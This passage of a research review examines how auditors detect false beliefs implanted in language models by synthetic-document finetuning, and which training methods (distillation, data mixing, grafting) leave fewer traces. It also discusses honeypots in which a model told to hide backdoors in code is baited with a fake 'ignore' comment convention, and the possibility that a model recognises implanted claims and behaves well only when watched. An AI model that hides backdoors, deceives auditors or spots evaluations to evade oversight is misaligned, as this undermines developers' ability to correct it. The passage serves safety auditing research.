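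An auditor using any of these probes still has to supply the statements to test. The auditor could run the probe over a large collection of facts, but that would work only if the probe rarely gave false alarms. The probe on Minerva-7B wrongly flagged 4 or 5 of 20 true premises, depending on the layer. At that rate, a collection of 10,000 ordinary facts would produce at least 2,000 false alarms.

### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

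An auditor might also detect a false claim by checking whether it fits with the model's related beliefs. For instance, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would probably have updated their science lessons. A model that accepts the discovery but not its consequences is inconsistent.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measured such effects in the 3B and 8B versions of Llama 3. It used three egregious claims, which were the cake advice, a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the idea that mathematical results depend on location. For each claim, the study tested 20 likely consequences, their negations, and 20 unrelated control statements. A mass-mean probe, trained on statements about what Spanish words mean, gave each statement a probability of being true. The table shows the average probabilities before and after the models were trained on the claims.

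| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cakes | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
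| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the 3B model, confidence in the consequences rose along with confidence in each claim, but beliefs in the control statements changed too. The 8B model mostly kept its beliefs about unrelated things. But for the claims about cakes and the dwarf planet, it learned the claim without becoming any more confident of the consequences, which is the kind of inconsistency an auditor would hope to find.

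Implanted beliefs would be hard to recognise without the figures from before fine-tuning. The 3B model already gave the dwarf planet claim a probability of 0.94 before it was fine-tuned, and even the mathematics claim got 0.68. An auditor who had only these readings might wrongly conclude that the model had been fine-tuned to believe the claims.

A cruder check doesn't require an earlier version of the model. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, so an implanted claim might push the total away from 1 on related subjects. In the averages above, the totals ranged from 0.87 to 1.23 before training and from 0.80 to 1.25 afterward. They moved further from 1 in all three 8B models, but closer to 1 in two of the three 3B models. Totals for single statements might be more informative than these averages, but with probes this noisy, ordinary inconsistency seems about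 as large as any that SDF adds.

Training on false claims also made it harder to tell truth from falsehood on unrelated subjects. The study tested this with 40 simple statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*." In the original 8B model, the probe's average probability was 0.88 higher for true statements than for false ones. After training on the false claims, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, and retraining the probe on the changed model did not restore it. Training on travel bookings or ordinary conversations did not change the gap, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did. None of the comparison models were trained on synthetic documents about a true claim, so the damage may come from the unusual type of text rather than from the false claims.

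Sutradhar and Roger found more damage when they tested whether models could tell real things from fictional ones. The original Qwen3-8B gave invented things a 0.8% chance of being real. Models trained by SDF on one false claim gave them 34% on average, but their estimates for real things stayed about the same. An auditor with no reference model could compare a suspect model's figure for invented things with those of other models of similar size, though true claims taught through synthetic documents might raise it too.

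Other side effects are even weaker evidence of falsity. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that when Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained models this way, gpt-oss-120b trailed off into random text instead of stopping in 2% to 10% of its answers, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did. Scores on general benchmarks also fell. Højmark and Scheurer attribute the trailing off to training documents that lack the chat format, which would have this effect whether they were true or false. One reader replied that doing SDF before chat training, instead of after it, gave a model that used the implanted knowledge and was as capable as one without it.

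## How far results on test models carry over

Nearly every success rate in the previous sections comes from models that researchers altered, usually with a standard recipe. An auditor who applies these rates to a real case assumes that the same detection methods will also find beliefs implanted in other ways. For instance, a saboteur might slip false examples into a company's ordinary training data, or train a new model on a tampered model's answers. The assumption fails if the methods respond to side effects of the standard recipe rather than to the belief. It is also shaky if the test models never held the belief.

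### The same behaviour from seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues tested the assumption by teaching models the same behaviour in different ways and comparing how easily they could read each model. They trained 61 versions of two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Some versions learned eight false facts about baking cakes, including that the oven should be at 450 °F. Others learned to favour Italian dishes when discussing food, or to bring up submarines when discussing military subjects.

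They taught each of these quirks in seven ways:

- SDF, with the synthetic documents alone or mixed with an equal number of web pages
- training on example conversations that show the quirk, alone or mixed with an equal number of unrelated ones
- preference training on pairs of answers, alone or mixed with an equal number of unrelated pairs
- preference training with the quirk built into OLMo's own post-training data, which the researchers call integrated training

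Preference training here means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$. It minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In the cake data, the two answers differed only in one fact, such as 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

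Integrated training is the most realistic of the seven. OLMo's developers have published their training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat a whole stage of post-training. They used about 378,000 preference pairs, and less than 2.5% of them contained the quirk. The resulting model resembles one whose ordinary training data happened to contain the falsehoods.

A quirk might be easier to detect simply because the model shows it more often. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the versions showed each quirk about equally often on 435 prompts about the relevant subject. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. The researchers also had a language model try to guess the quirk from each version's ordinary answers. It did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained by SDF, so they left all the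 SDF submarine models out of their main results.

They then compared each remaining model with a reference model, using activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens. For oracles and steering, a language model had to identify the quirk from the output without being told what it was. For the two lenses, a judge that had been told the quirk counted the relevant words.

### The cake models

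The cake models were generally hard to interpret, perhaps partly because they had learned the false facts only weakly. The OLMo versions gave false advice in 23% to 31% of their answers about cakes, compared with 3% for the original model. The version trained only on synthetic documents was trained on 960 of them, fewer than the 2,000 to 10,000 at which Slocum and colleagues typically saw belief appear.

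*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) applies Patchscope to the same OLMo models, following the ADL procedure on web pages. The table combines its results with the logit-lens results from Szablewski and colleagues. The lens column gives the total probability of baking-related words at the last layer, and the Patchscope column gives the share of words that a judge considered relevant.

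| Training | Answers with false advice | Logit lens | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 30.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 29.7% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Preference pairs alone | 28.5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Example conversations, mixed | 29.0% | below 0.01% | 0% |
| Example conversations alone | 30.6% | 0.04% | 0% |
| SDF, mixed | 24.4% | 2.1% | 25.2% |
| SDF alone | 23.4% | 2.4% | 22.5% |

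The SDF models gave false advice slightly less often than the other five models, yet they were the only ones in which Patchscope found more than a trace of baking. The word "Culinary" in an ADL result may therefore reflect how the model was trained more than what it believes.

The overfitting hypothesis may explain why the trace is missing in the preference-trained models. Both answers in each pair are about baking, so representing baking on all text makes both more probable, and the two gains largely cancel in the loss. This can't explain the missing trace in the models trained on example conversations, which learned only from answers that show the quirk. But their training data contained baking answers only after questions about baking, so training did less to encourage representing baking elsewhere. These models were also trained on more examples than the SDF models, so a shortage of data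 doesn't explain the missing trace.

Larger models can also lack a trace. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have clinical biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. They trained the models only on the choice of answer in multiple-choice questions. Even without unrelated data mixed in, at most about 1% of the Patchscope words were relevant to the bias.

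Chance seems to explain little of the variation between training methods. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models twice with the data in a different order, and nearly all the scores stayed close to the originals. This is a weak check, because many of the original scores were low and had little room to vary. The starting model mattered more. For the cake facts, the training methods ranked quite differently in Gemma than in OLMo, so an auditor can't assume that the ranking in the table holds for other models.

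### Integrated and distilled models

For all three quirks and both starting models, integrated training produced models that were the hardest or second hardest to read with oracles and steering, or very close to it. One exception was that the logit lens worked quite well for detecting the taste for Italian food in the integrated OLMo model. On average, the oracle results led to the right quirk in 10.8% of verdicts for integrated models, compared with 41.1% for trained models overall. Half of the verdicts needed only the right topic to count as correct, so these figures overstate how often an auditor would learn the whole claim.

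The integrated models' bad oracle and steering scores often stayed about the same when Szablewski and colleagues repeated the comparison with a closer reference model, although the logit-lens scores changed a lot. The original reference model came from before the whole preference stage, so it might have been too distant to give good scores. The closer one had been through the same stage without the quirk.

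Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers, made models even harder to interpret. The researchers asked each trained model questions on the relevant subject, then trained a clean copy of the other starting model on its answers, so each OLMo student had a Gemma teacher and vice versa. They stopped training when the student showed the quirk about as often as its teacher.

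| Models | Correct verdicts with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| All their students | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of SDF models | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained models, including integrated ones | 5.6% |

The students were 2.5 times less readable on average, and their average accuracy was lower for every quirk and both starting models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data is written in an unnatural style that leaves a trace of its own. A student is instead trained only on its teacher's answers, which mostly resemble the teacher's normal writing.

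Distillation alone doesn't guarantee this effect. Students whose teachers had the quirk only in their instructions were among the easiest to read, but the comparison is unfair because these teachers also brought up the quirk in unrelated answers. The results with trained teachers suggest that a model built on another model's output could pick up a false belief without the traces that would have revealed it in the teacher.

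Three further results limit what an auditor can expect. First, the methods worked better with a reference model whenever they found more than noise. Without one to subtract, the logit lens gave relevant words a total probability of less than 0.01% at every tested layer of the cake models. Second, sparse autoencoders found little. Of 12 Gemma models with the food or submarine quirk, only one scored above the noise level on unrelated prompts, and only slightly (6.2% of active features were relevant, against a threshold of 5.7%). The autoencoders did better on prompts about military subjects, but an auditor would have to know to ask about those. Third, regenerating the training data for the submarine quirk with a different procedure changed how readable the models were, even though the quirk, the training methods and the strength of the behaviour stayed about the same.

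The study used models with 1 billion weights and harmless quirks, and two of the three quirks were habits or preferences rather than false beliefs. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate the detection rate for a large model with a dangerous false belief. They do show that the way a model was trained can determine whether a detection method works, so a detection rate measured with only one training method is a poor guide to other cases.

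### Does mixing hide the trace?

The study also complicates the earlier finding that adding unrelated text weakens the ADL trace. Szablewski and colleagues could compare mixed and unmixed OLMo models in eight cases. Mixing substantially lowered oracle accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Logit lens scores showed a moderate tendency to be lower for mixed models, though many results were too close to noise to use. There were too few steering results to draw a conclusion.

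When Minder and colleagues added web pages, the implanted beliefs weakened along with the trace, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour about equally strong. The newer comparison therefore removes one reason for the trace to fade, which is that the model has learned less of the claim. This matters most for the earlier Llama results, where belief fell sharply.

The studies also used different starting models and mostly different measures. An oracle might still extract a subject from activation differences that no longer translate into single words. But the difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because Patchscope also found about as many relevant words in the mixed OLMo cake model as in the unmixed one.

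The amount of training may explain more. The mixed cake model was trained on only 1,440 texts, half of them synthetic and half web pages. Training on web pages can teach a model to represent baking only where it is relevant, but 720 pages may be too few. No one has tested this directly, for example by matching the strength of belief in models trained on 40,000 documents.

So far, mixing web pages into the fine-tuning data seems to hide signs of fine-tuning very well in some cases but not reliably, and adding web pages alone doesn't make a test realistic.

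Mixing in other data can also leave evidence of its own. When Wang, Bau and Wallace added general chat data to their clinical models' training, a judge could more easily tell the models' reasoning from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one set of chat data, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. Such a change shows that someone trained the model further, but not what they taught it.

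### Side effects that other recipes avoid

Some test models show damage that would make tampering easy to suspect. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined several public collections of test models, including the *AuditBench* models trained on documents about the fictional PRISM-4. The Qwen versions mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 answers without being told they were PRISM-4. When asked what had inspired the author to write "this book", one model answered that PRISM-4's communication style had.

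In a sample of 300 such answers, 41% had no connection with the question. About half of those also presented the model's hidden behaviour as a documented fact. An auditor could discover the behaviour just by chatting with these models about anything for long enough, but a saboteur who tested a model before releasing it would probably notice these answers too.

A developer of *AuditBench* replied that the team had hardly used the Qwen models and that its main results came from Llama. Another reader found the evidence of general damage weak, but agreed that the hidden behaviours were too conspicuous for a stress test. Independent researchers reported a way to exploit the leaks. They had a model write many texts and picked out those that were much more predictable to it than to a reference model. An auditor with these texts found the hidden behaviour 73% of the time on *AuditBench* and nearly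 always on the models trained on documents. The researchers warned that future deceptive models might not leak in this way, so success on these models could be misleading.

Less damaged models are sometimes easier to read. In 19 of the OLMo models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues, Wang, Bau and Wallace found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). With the J-lens, they found more evidence of a racial bias in the more accurate of their clinical models, but less evidence of a gender bias in those better at conversation.

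These correlations may have other causes. In a separate set of 80 models with hidden decision rules, the more capable models at first seemed easier to audit. But the same pattern appeared with an agent that saw only ten fixed answers and never used the model, so the model's capability couldn't have helped the agent. Simpler rules were easier to guess and also damaged a model less when researchers trained them in.

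Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found a way to implant false beliefs with much less damage. Researchers usually apply SDF to a model that has already been through chat training and other post-training. Nutter and colleagues instead train an adapter on the earlier pre-trained version, then add the resulting change in weights to the finished model. They call this grafting:

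$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta_{\text{base}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{post}}$ stands for the finished model's weights and $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ for the change learned on the pre-trained version. The two versions have the same architecture, so the change fits without modification. Anyone can do this with a public model whose developers have released both versions.

The comparison between grafting and ordinary SDF used five false claims in Qwen3-14B. Grafting implanted the claims slightly less strongly, so the comparison also included an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary SDF model, whose belief was about as strong as the grafted model's.

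| Model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Separation of real from made-up things | Decisiveness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary SDF, similar belief | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

All scores are out of 100. The separation score is the average probability of being real that the model assigns to real things, minus the average it assigns to invented things. The last column measures how strongly and consistently the model prefers some things to others. The grafted model scored close to the original on the last three measures, while the ordinary SDF model scored much worse.

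As described earlier, SDF can make a model more willing to believe in things that don't exist. This is one of the few signs that an auditor could look for without guessing the subject of the documents, but grafting and masked tags can weaken it. In models with hidden behaviours, ordinary SDF raised the probability that Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%, while grafting raised it only to 25%. Putting a masked tag in front of each document also removed much of the effect, though it weakened the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach. A grafted or tagged model might therefore look normal when tested on which things are real and which are fictional.

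Nutter and colleagues also trained a pre-trained model on documents about a concern for animal welfare and then post-trained it. The resulting model believed in the fictional entities from the documents as firmly as the ordinary SDF model did. But its belief in other made-up things was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model not trained on the documents. Their post-training used 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use, and more post-training might erode the concern or any remaining traces.

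These experiments measured belief and damage, but did not test whether an auditor could find the belief. A grafted model might still show an ADL trace. If a saboteur grafted a false claim onto a public model, an auditor could compare the result with the public original, and the two would differ only by a change learned from narrow documents. If the saboteur instead added the documents before post-training, the auditor might have no clean reference model, and the later training could obscure the trace.

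### Do the test models hold beliefs at all?

A method can also fail a test because the model doesn't believe what the researchers think it believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving raise this problem for lie detectors in *Did you lie?* (2026), where they count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model trained to deny knowing a secret may be lying, or it may have learned the denial as a reflex without representing the secret at all. If it is a reflex, a detector that reports no lie is right, but the test marks it as wrong.

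A survey of seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to deceive or hide something found limited evidence that most of them held the relevant beliefs. For *AuditBench* and two other families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The best evidence came from models trained to treat the user as a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. A model with such a belief should also use it in new situations, such as translating a sentence into a language whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. But in such tests, the version trained to believe that the user was a woman treated the user as a man 23% of the time.

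Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models. To check that these models held the hidden beliefs, they kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. Three detectors based on activations or token probabilities had been right 81% to 85% of the time on models that were merely instructed to lie, where guessing would give 50%. On the new models, they were right only 50% to 65% of the time. A judge that read the models' reasoning was right 82% of the time, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected for reasoning that mentioned the belief.

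A probe that reads a model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" was right 85% of the time when instructions made the model hide the user's gender, but it did worse on models trained to hide it. Because the lie was the same in both cases, this is further evidence that a detector's accuracy can depend on how researchers produced a behaviour, although all 13 trained models were built on two closely related Qwen models.

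The survey covered models meant to lie, so it doesn't show that models with implanted false facts lack beliefs. The best models with implanted facts, such as those Slocum and colleagues trained, have passed much stricter tests. But Szablewski and colleagues' cake models passed only a behavioural test, and gave the false advice in less than a third of their answers. If a method fails to read a belief in such a model, that is weaker evidence against the method than if it fails to read a belief that a model reliably uses and defends.

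Stricter checks can exclude test models whose beliefs are hard to detect. As Cooney and colleagues point out, verifying that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of detection, so verified test models can contain only beliefs that some method already reveals. Verification is easier for researchers who implant a false fact, because they know the claim and can ask about it directly. Even so, they might discard a model that recommends 350 °F in every recipe and sets the oven to 450 °F only when it writes software for a commercial bakery. A saboteur might prefer that model, and success rates on the models that passed the checks would be a poor guide to the chance of catching it.

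## When the evidence supports a finding of tampering

Suppose an auditor suspects that someone planted false claims in a released chat model. The researchers in the previous sections nearly always knew that the model had been through special training, but this auditor doesn't, and has to infer somebody's intention from a trace in the model. That inference takes five steps, and a method that helps with one may be useless for the next.

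| What the auditor has to show | What can show it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The trace is real | ADL, Diff Mining or a crosscoder, run on control models too | Almost any fine-tuning changes a model |
| It comes from training on a subject | The same methods, and letting the model complete raw text | Whether the text was accurate |
| The training asserted a particular claim | Amplified text, direct questions, comparison with a reference model's answers | Claims that affect the model only in certain settings |
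| The claim is false | Reference works, experts, records | Claims that nobody outside can check |
| Someone meant to plant it | The training data, and records of who trained the model and why | Usually everything, if the auditor has only the model |

### From a trace to a claim

An auditor learns very little from finding that the suspect's activations differ from a clean model's. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to a set of questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe could then distinguish the two copies' activations almost perfectly, which seems to offer a way to detect training on falsehoods.

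A probe's ability to tell two fine-tuned copies of a model apart is not enough to show that one was trained on wrong answers. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to the difference between right and wrong answers, and a probe could also tell these apart almost perfectly, from the first layer on. The directions that separated this pair hardly overlapped with those that separated the original pair, so training on wrong answers may have had a distinct effect. But the probe for wrong answers did little better than chance when the questions were reworded.

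The auditor therefore needs a trace with readable content. If "Culinary" comes up when the suspect model processes unrelated web pages, but not when the reference model or a model fine-tuned on something else does, that is good evidence that the suspect model was trained on cooking. The auditor can then look for the claim itself by generating amplified text or asking both models for baking advice. If the suspect model repeatedly gives 450 °F and the reference model gives 350 °F, the auditor has found the claim.

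It is much harder if the model relies on the claim only in some settings, for example when it writes software for commercial ovens. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a possible test for such cases. They fine-tune the suspect on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small random share $p$ of the trainable weights. They do the same to a control model. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less training to show it everywhere. The measure is

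$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)},$$

where $e(p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share $p$ of the weights, and $e(1)$ is the same score after training all of them.

The researchers built five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehave only when their instructions say that nobody will review the answers. One of them, for example, stops warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control that always behaved well. Ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's answer, produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the altered models and the controls. An auditor who tried these techniques only on an altered model might have taken the results as evidence of tampering. When the researchers trained 5% of the weights, every altered model learned its bad behaviour more readily than its control did.

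The test also separated seven *AuditBench* models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples that were related to each hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly. An auditor therefore needn't guess the exact behaviour, but a positive result doesn't establish it either. The share of weights trained also matters, because if it is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn equally well. Kane and colleagues tested behaviours, not beliefs, so it is a guess that the method would expose a false claim about ovens. A model trained on accurate baking advice might also learn the false temperature unusually quickly.

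### False claims with innocent causes

Once the auditor knows the claim, checking it means consulting sources outside the model, because a truth probe can at best show what the model represents as true. Even if the claim is false, the model could have picked it up in several ordinary ways.

The most common innocent explanation is probably domain adaptation, where a company fine-tunes a model for its own line of work. This can leave a readable trace of the subject in the model, and the company's documents may contain mistakes or be out of date. If a hospital trains a model on its old treatment guidelines, the model could confidently recommend a dose that was correct, or at least accepted, when the guidelines were written but that the hospital has since abandoned.

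Wang, Bau and Wallace trained biases into their clinical models, including a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. They chose such biases because a medical model might plausibly absorb them in ordinary training. Rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women, so a model could learn the pattern from accurate records and then wrongly apply it to patients whose symptoms suggest something else. An auditor can expose the bias by changing only the patient's sex in a case description and checking whether the diagnosis changes, but this test can't show whether someone planted the bias.

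Repetition of a false claim in the training data is not conclusive evidence of tampering unless the documents containing it are independent. A recipe website with a faulty script for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit could put one wrong figure on thousands of pages. The auditor should check whether the documents share a source before treating the number of them as evidence that the error was deliberate.

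Signs that a model was trained on synthetic documents suggest deliberate training, but not necessarily tampering, since developers now use such documents openly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models on machine-written documents about the principles it wants them to follow, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In experiments, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has applied the techniques in the post to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

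One experiment used 14 million tokens of stories and another about 30 million, similar to the 20 million usually used for a single false claim in studies of implanted beliefs. An auditor with access to the right versions of a model might therefore find evidence of synthetic documents even though nobody had tampered with it. The improvement in behaviour also survived later reinforcement learning (training by reward), so the effects of such documents don't necessarily disappear before release.

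Some of these documents are also hard to classify as true or false. Kutasov and colleagues compared several styles of document, including some that describe what Claude "empirically" tends to do. Such a description could be false when written and become true because the model trains on it. An auditor who checked it against the finished model would find nothing wrong.

### Intention

No known feature of a model's weights records why someone trained it. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers check an implanted belief in essentially the same way as any other, so a belief that passes every test of strength could be an ordinary mistake. The fine-tuning test has the same limitation, because Kane and colleagues also got positive results for two tendencies they describe as naturally occurring: Gemma 3 27B's expressions of distress in long conversations, and a Qwen model's habit of claiming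 to have run code that it hadn't.

Some findings inside the model can still make an innocent explanation less likely. One example is a model sold as a general assistant that differs from its public original mainly in its outputs about one company's product, especially if it produces denials of a claim under direct questioning but acts on that claim elsewhere. A careless marketing department could produce most of this pattern, so the auditor would want to see the training files, the instructions that produced them, and a record of who had access. A universe context that lays out a false story, with a request for thousands of documents supporting it, would be close to proof of planting.

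Deliberately implanting a false belief in a model may not amount to tampering. "Tampering" implies that whoever did it lacked permission or hid it from people who relied on the model. Researchers plant false claims in test models and publish the models, and a developer may plant one in its own model for a safety test.

An auditor who has only the suspect model and a good reference model can support a limited finding, for example, that the suspect model asserts a particular false claim, that the reference model does not, and that recent training on the subject probably caused the difference. This is usually enough to justify no longer using the suspect model. To accuse someone of tampering, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model.

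### What an alarm is worth

Before tracing the claim, an auditor may have only an alarm from a screening method. How much the alarm means depends on how many models are tampered with to begin with. If a share $\pi$ of models is tampered with, the method detects a share $d$ of those, and it raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of clean models, then

$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

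Suppose that 1 model in 100 has been tampered with and that the method detects 91% of the tampered models, the rate at which the ADL agent found at least the rough subject. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have been tampered with, and the method flags 91 of them.

| False alarm rate | Alarms from the 9,900 clean models | Chance that an alarm means tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 91 / 1,081, or about 8% |
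| 1% | 99 | 91 / 190, or about 48% |

The base rate and both false alarm rates are assumptions. Nobody knows how many released models contain planted claims. The 91% was measured, but on test models with strong traces, so it is probably too high for real tampering.

The right false alarm rate also depends on what counts as an alarm. If an alarm means only that a model was trained on a narrow subject, a working method should raise one for every model adapted to law or cookery, and the false alarm rate among such models could be far above 10%. An alarm that requires a specific false claim would be rarer and would be stronger evidence of tampering.

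A second method can help a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes. With a 10% false alarm rate, a second alarm from an independent, equally accurate method would raise the chance of tampering from 8% to about 46%. ADL and Diff Mining are not independent, because both respond to narrow training. If a model harmlessly fine-tuned on cookbooks sets off one, it will probably set off the other, so the second alarm leaves the chance near 8%. Checking the suspected claim in a reference work is a better second test.

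### Measured false alarms

The main studies of implanted beliefs don't provide a false alarm rate for tampering, since researchers had deliberately altered every model in the ADL experiments and in *AuditBench*. A few studies include harmless controls, but only a small number, and they use them to answer narrower questions. Brzozowski and colleagues, for example, recovered the subject from all ten of their harmlessly trained models, which is a reason not to treat a recovered subject as a sign of tampering.

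The most closely related study tested detection of harmful fine-tuning rather than false beliefs. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent that screens models customers fine-tune through a company's service. The agent was tested on eight models whose training secretly removed safeguards or caused other misbehaviour, and on five harmless ones. It could read the training data, question the models from before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. It audited each model 20 times and gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

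| What the agent could use | Detection with no false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

If 1 model in 100 were harmful, an alarm from the agent with all tools would be right about 36% of the time. An alarm based on questions alone would be right about 1.4% of the time, hardly better than the 1% expected from picking a model at random. This is worrying for an auditor who has no training data, although questions might be better at detecting a false claim than an attack that stays hidden until someone types a secret code.

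These figures are also fragile. The five harmless models received 100 audits in total, so a 1% false alarm rate is a single false alarm. Ruling it out reduces detection with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. Five models also can't represent the variety of harmless fine-tuning, however often the agent audits them.

Some harmless models scored high because the agent had found real flaws that nobody intended. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and one trained on insecure code for teaching could have helped an attacker. The same would happen in a search for false beliefs, because every large model has some, and a more thorough auditor will find more of them.

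Combining audits reduced the problem. When a second agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving a score, it detected 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, using only training data and questions. A single audit with the same tools detected 5.6%. Repetition probably helps because one agent can fixate on an odd example, but it can't help much when a harmless model really has the feature the auditor is looking for.

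### When the right reference model is missing

An auditor often can't get the version of the model from just before the suspected tampering. Developers of open models often publish the base model, the version from before chat training, but the difference between it and the suspect model includes everything the model learned about being an assistant.

Using a base model for the comparison doesn't necessarily hide an implanted claim. When Minder and colleagues did this, the trace was weaker but the agent's grades were about the same. But they tested this only on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, with no other text mixed into the synthetic documents, so a fainter trace might well be missed.

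Comparing the suspect model with the base model also makes it harder to say who was responsible. If the auditor also has the developer's official chat model, they can compare the suspect model with both. A trace that appears in the comparison with the base model but not in the one with the official chat model probably came from the developer's own training. In the Claude experiments, for instance, Kutasov and colleagues trained the base model on synthetic documents before training it on chat examples, so traces of those documents would show up in a comparison with the base model.

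Most of the methods that Szablewski and colleagues tested worked less well without an earlier version of the model. The auditor can still report an unusual error that unrelated models don't share, but won't know when the error arose or what caused it.

### What a clean result shows

A clean result lowers the probability of tampering by an amount that depends on how often the method detects the kind of tampering that might have happened. In the earlier example with a 10% false alarm rate, if the method really detects 91% of tampered models, a clean result lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.1%. If it detects only 20%, the probability falls to about 0.9%.

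Traces can be weak for many reasons, some deliberate and some not, and how often this happens in real cases is unknown. A clean ADL result is therefore evidence mainly against recent, undiluted training on one subject, not against planted claims in general.

An auditor can give a firmer answer to the narrower question of how often a model is wrong on a defined set of questions. A hospital that wants to use a model for advice on doses could draw 500 questions at random from the 10,000 it cares about and check every answer against its formulary. If all 500 are right, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model gets fewer than about 0.6% of the 10,000 wrong. This limit covers both planted and ordinary errors, so the hospital doesn't need to know where they came from. But about 60 answers could still be wrong, and someone who wanted to do harm might need only one. The hospital would therefore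 have to check every answer about the most dangerous drugs.

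## What detectability means for honeypots

Developers use honeypots to test what a model would do if it expected no consequences. A honeypot gives the model an apparent chance to misbehave unseen while the developers watch. The result is informative only if the model believes the false premise, and the model may doubt a convenient statement in its prompt. Implanting the premise with SDF is one way to make it more credible.

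### The "ignore" comment experiment

Wang and colleagues tried this in April 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. A system prompt told the model to act as a deceptive coding assistant and hide a subtle backdoor in the code it wrote for users. The researchers used SDF to implant the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "# ignore the below code". A model that believed this would have a reason to put such a comment above its backdoors, and a text search could then find them.

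The model with the deceptive prompt almost always tried to insert a backdoor. After SDF, it sometimes added an "ignore" comment as well. But when it was shown descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely, it almost never chose the false one, so its comments relied on a claim that it rejected when asked to compare the two.

SDF was unnecessary here, because stating the claim in the system prompt also led the model to fall for the honeypot. Wang and colleagues expected SDF to matter more for a model that ignores prompt statements it doesn't believe. Their model had been told to misbehave and wasn't trying to hide this from its developers, so it had little reason to look for a trap.

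Minder and colleagues later tested ADL on five claims, including the same one. Outsiders have therefore learned to read the traces that this bait leaves in a model.

### The argument against implanted bait

Implanted claims leave detectable traces in a model's activations, and the model might be able to use those traces to recognise that a claim was implanted. If it did, it would discount the claim and behave as though someone were watching. Its good behaviour in the honeypot would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

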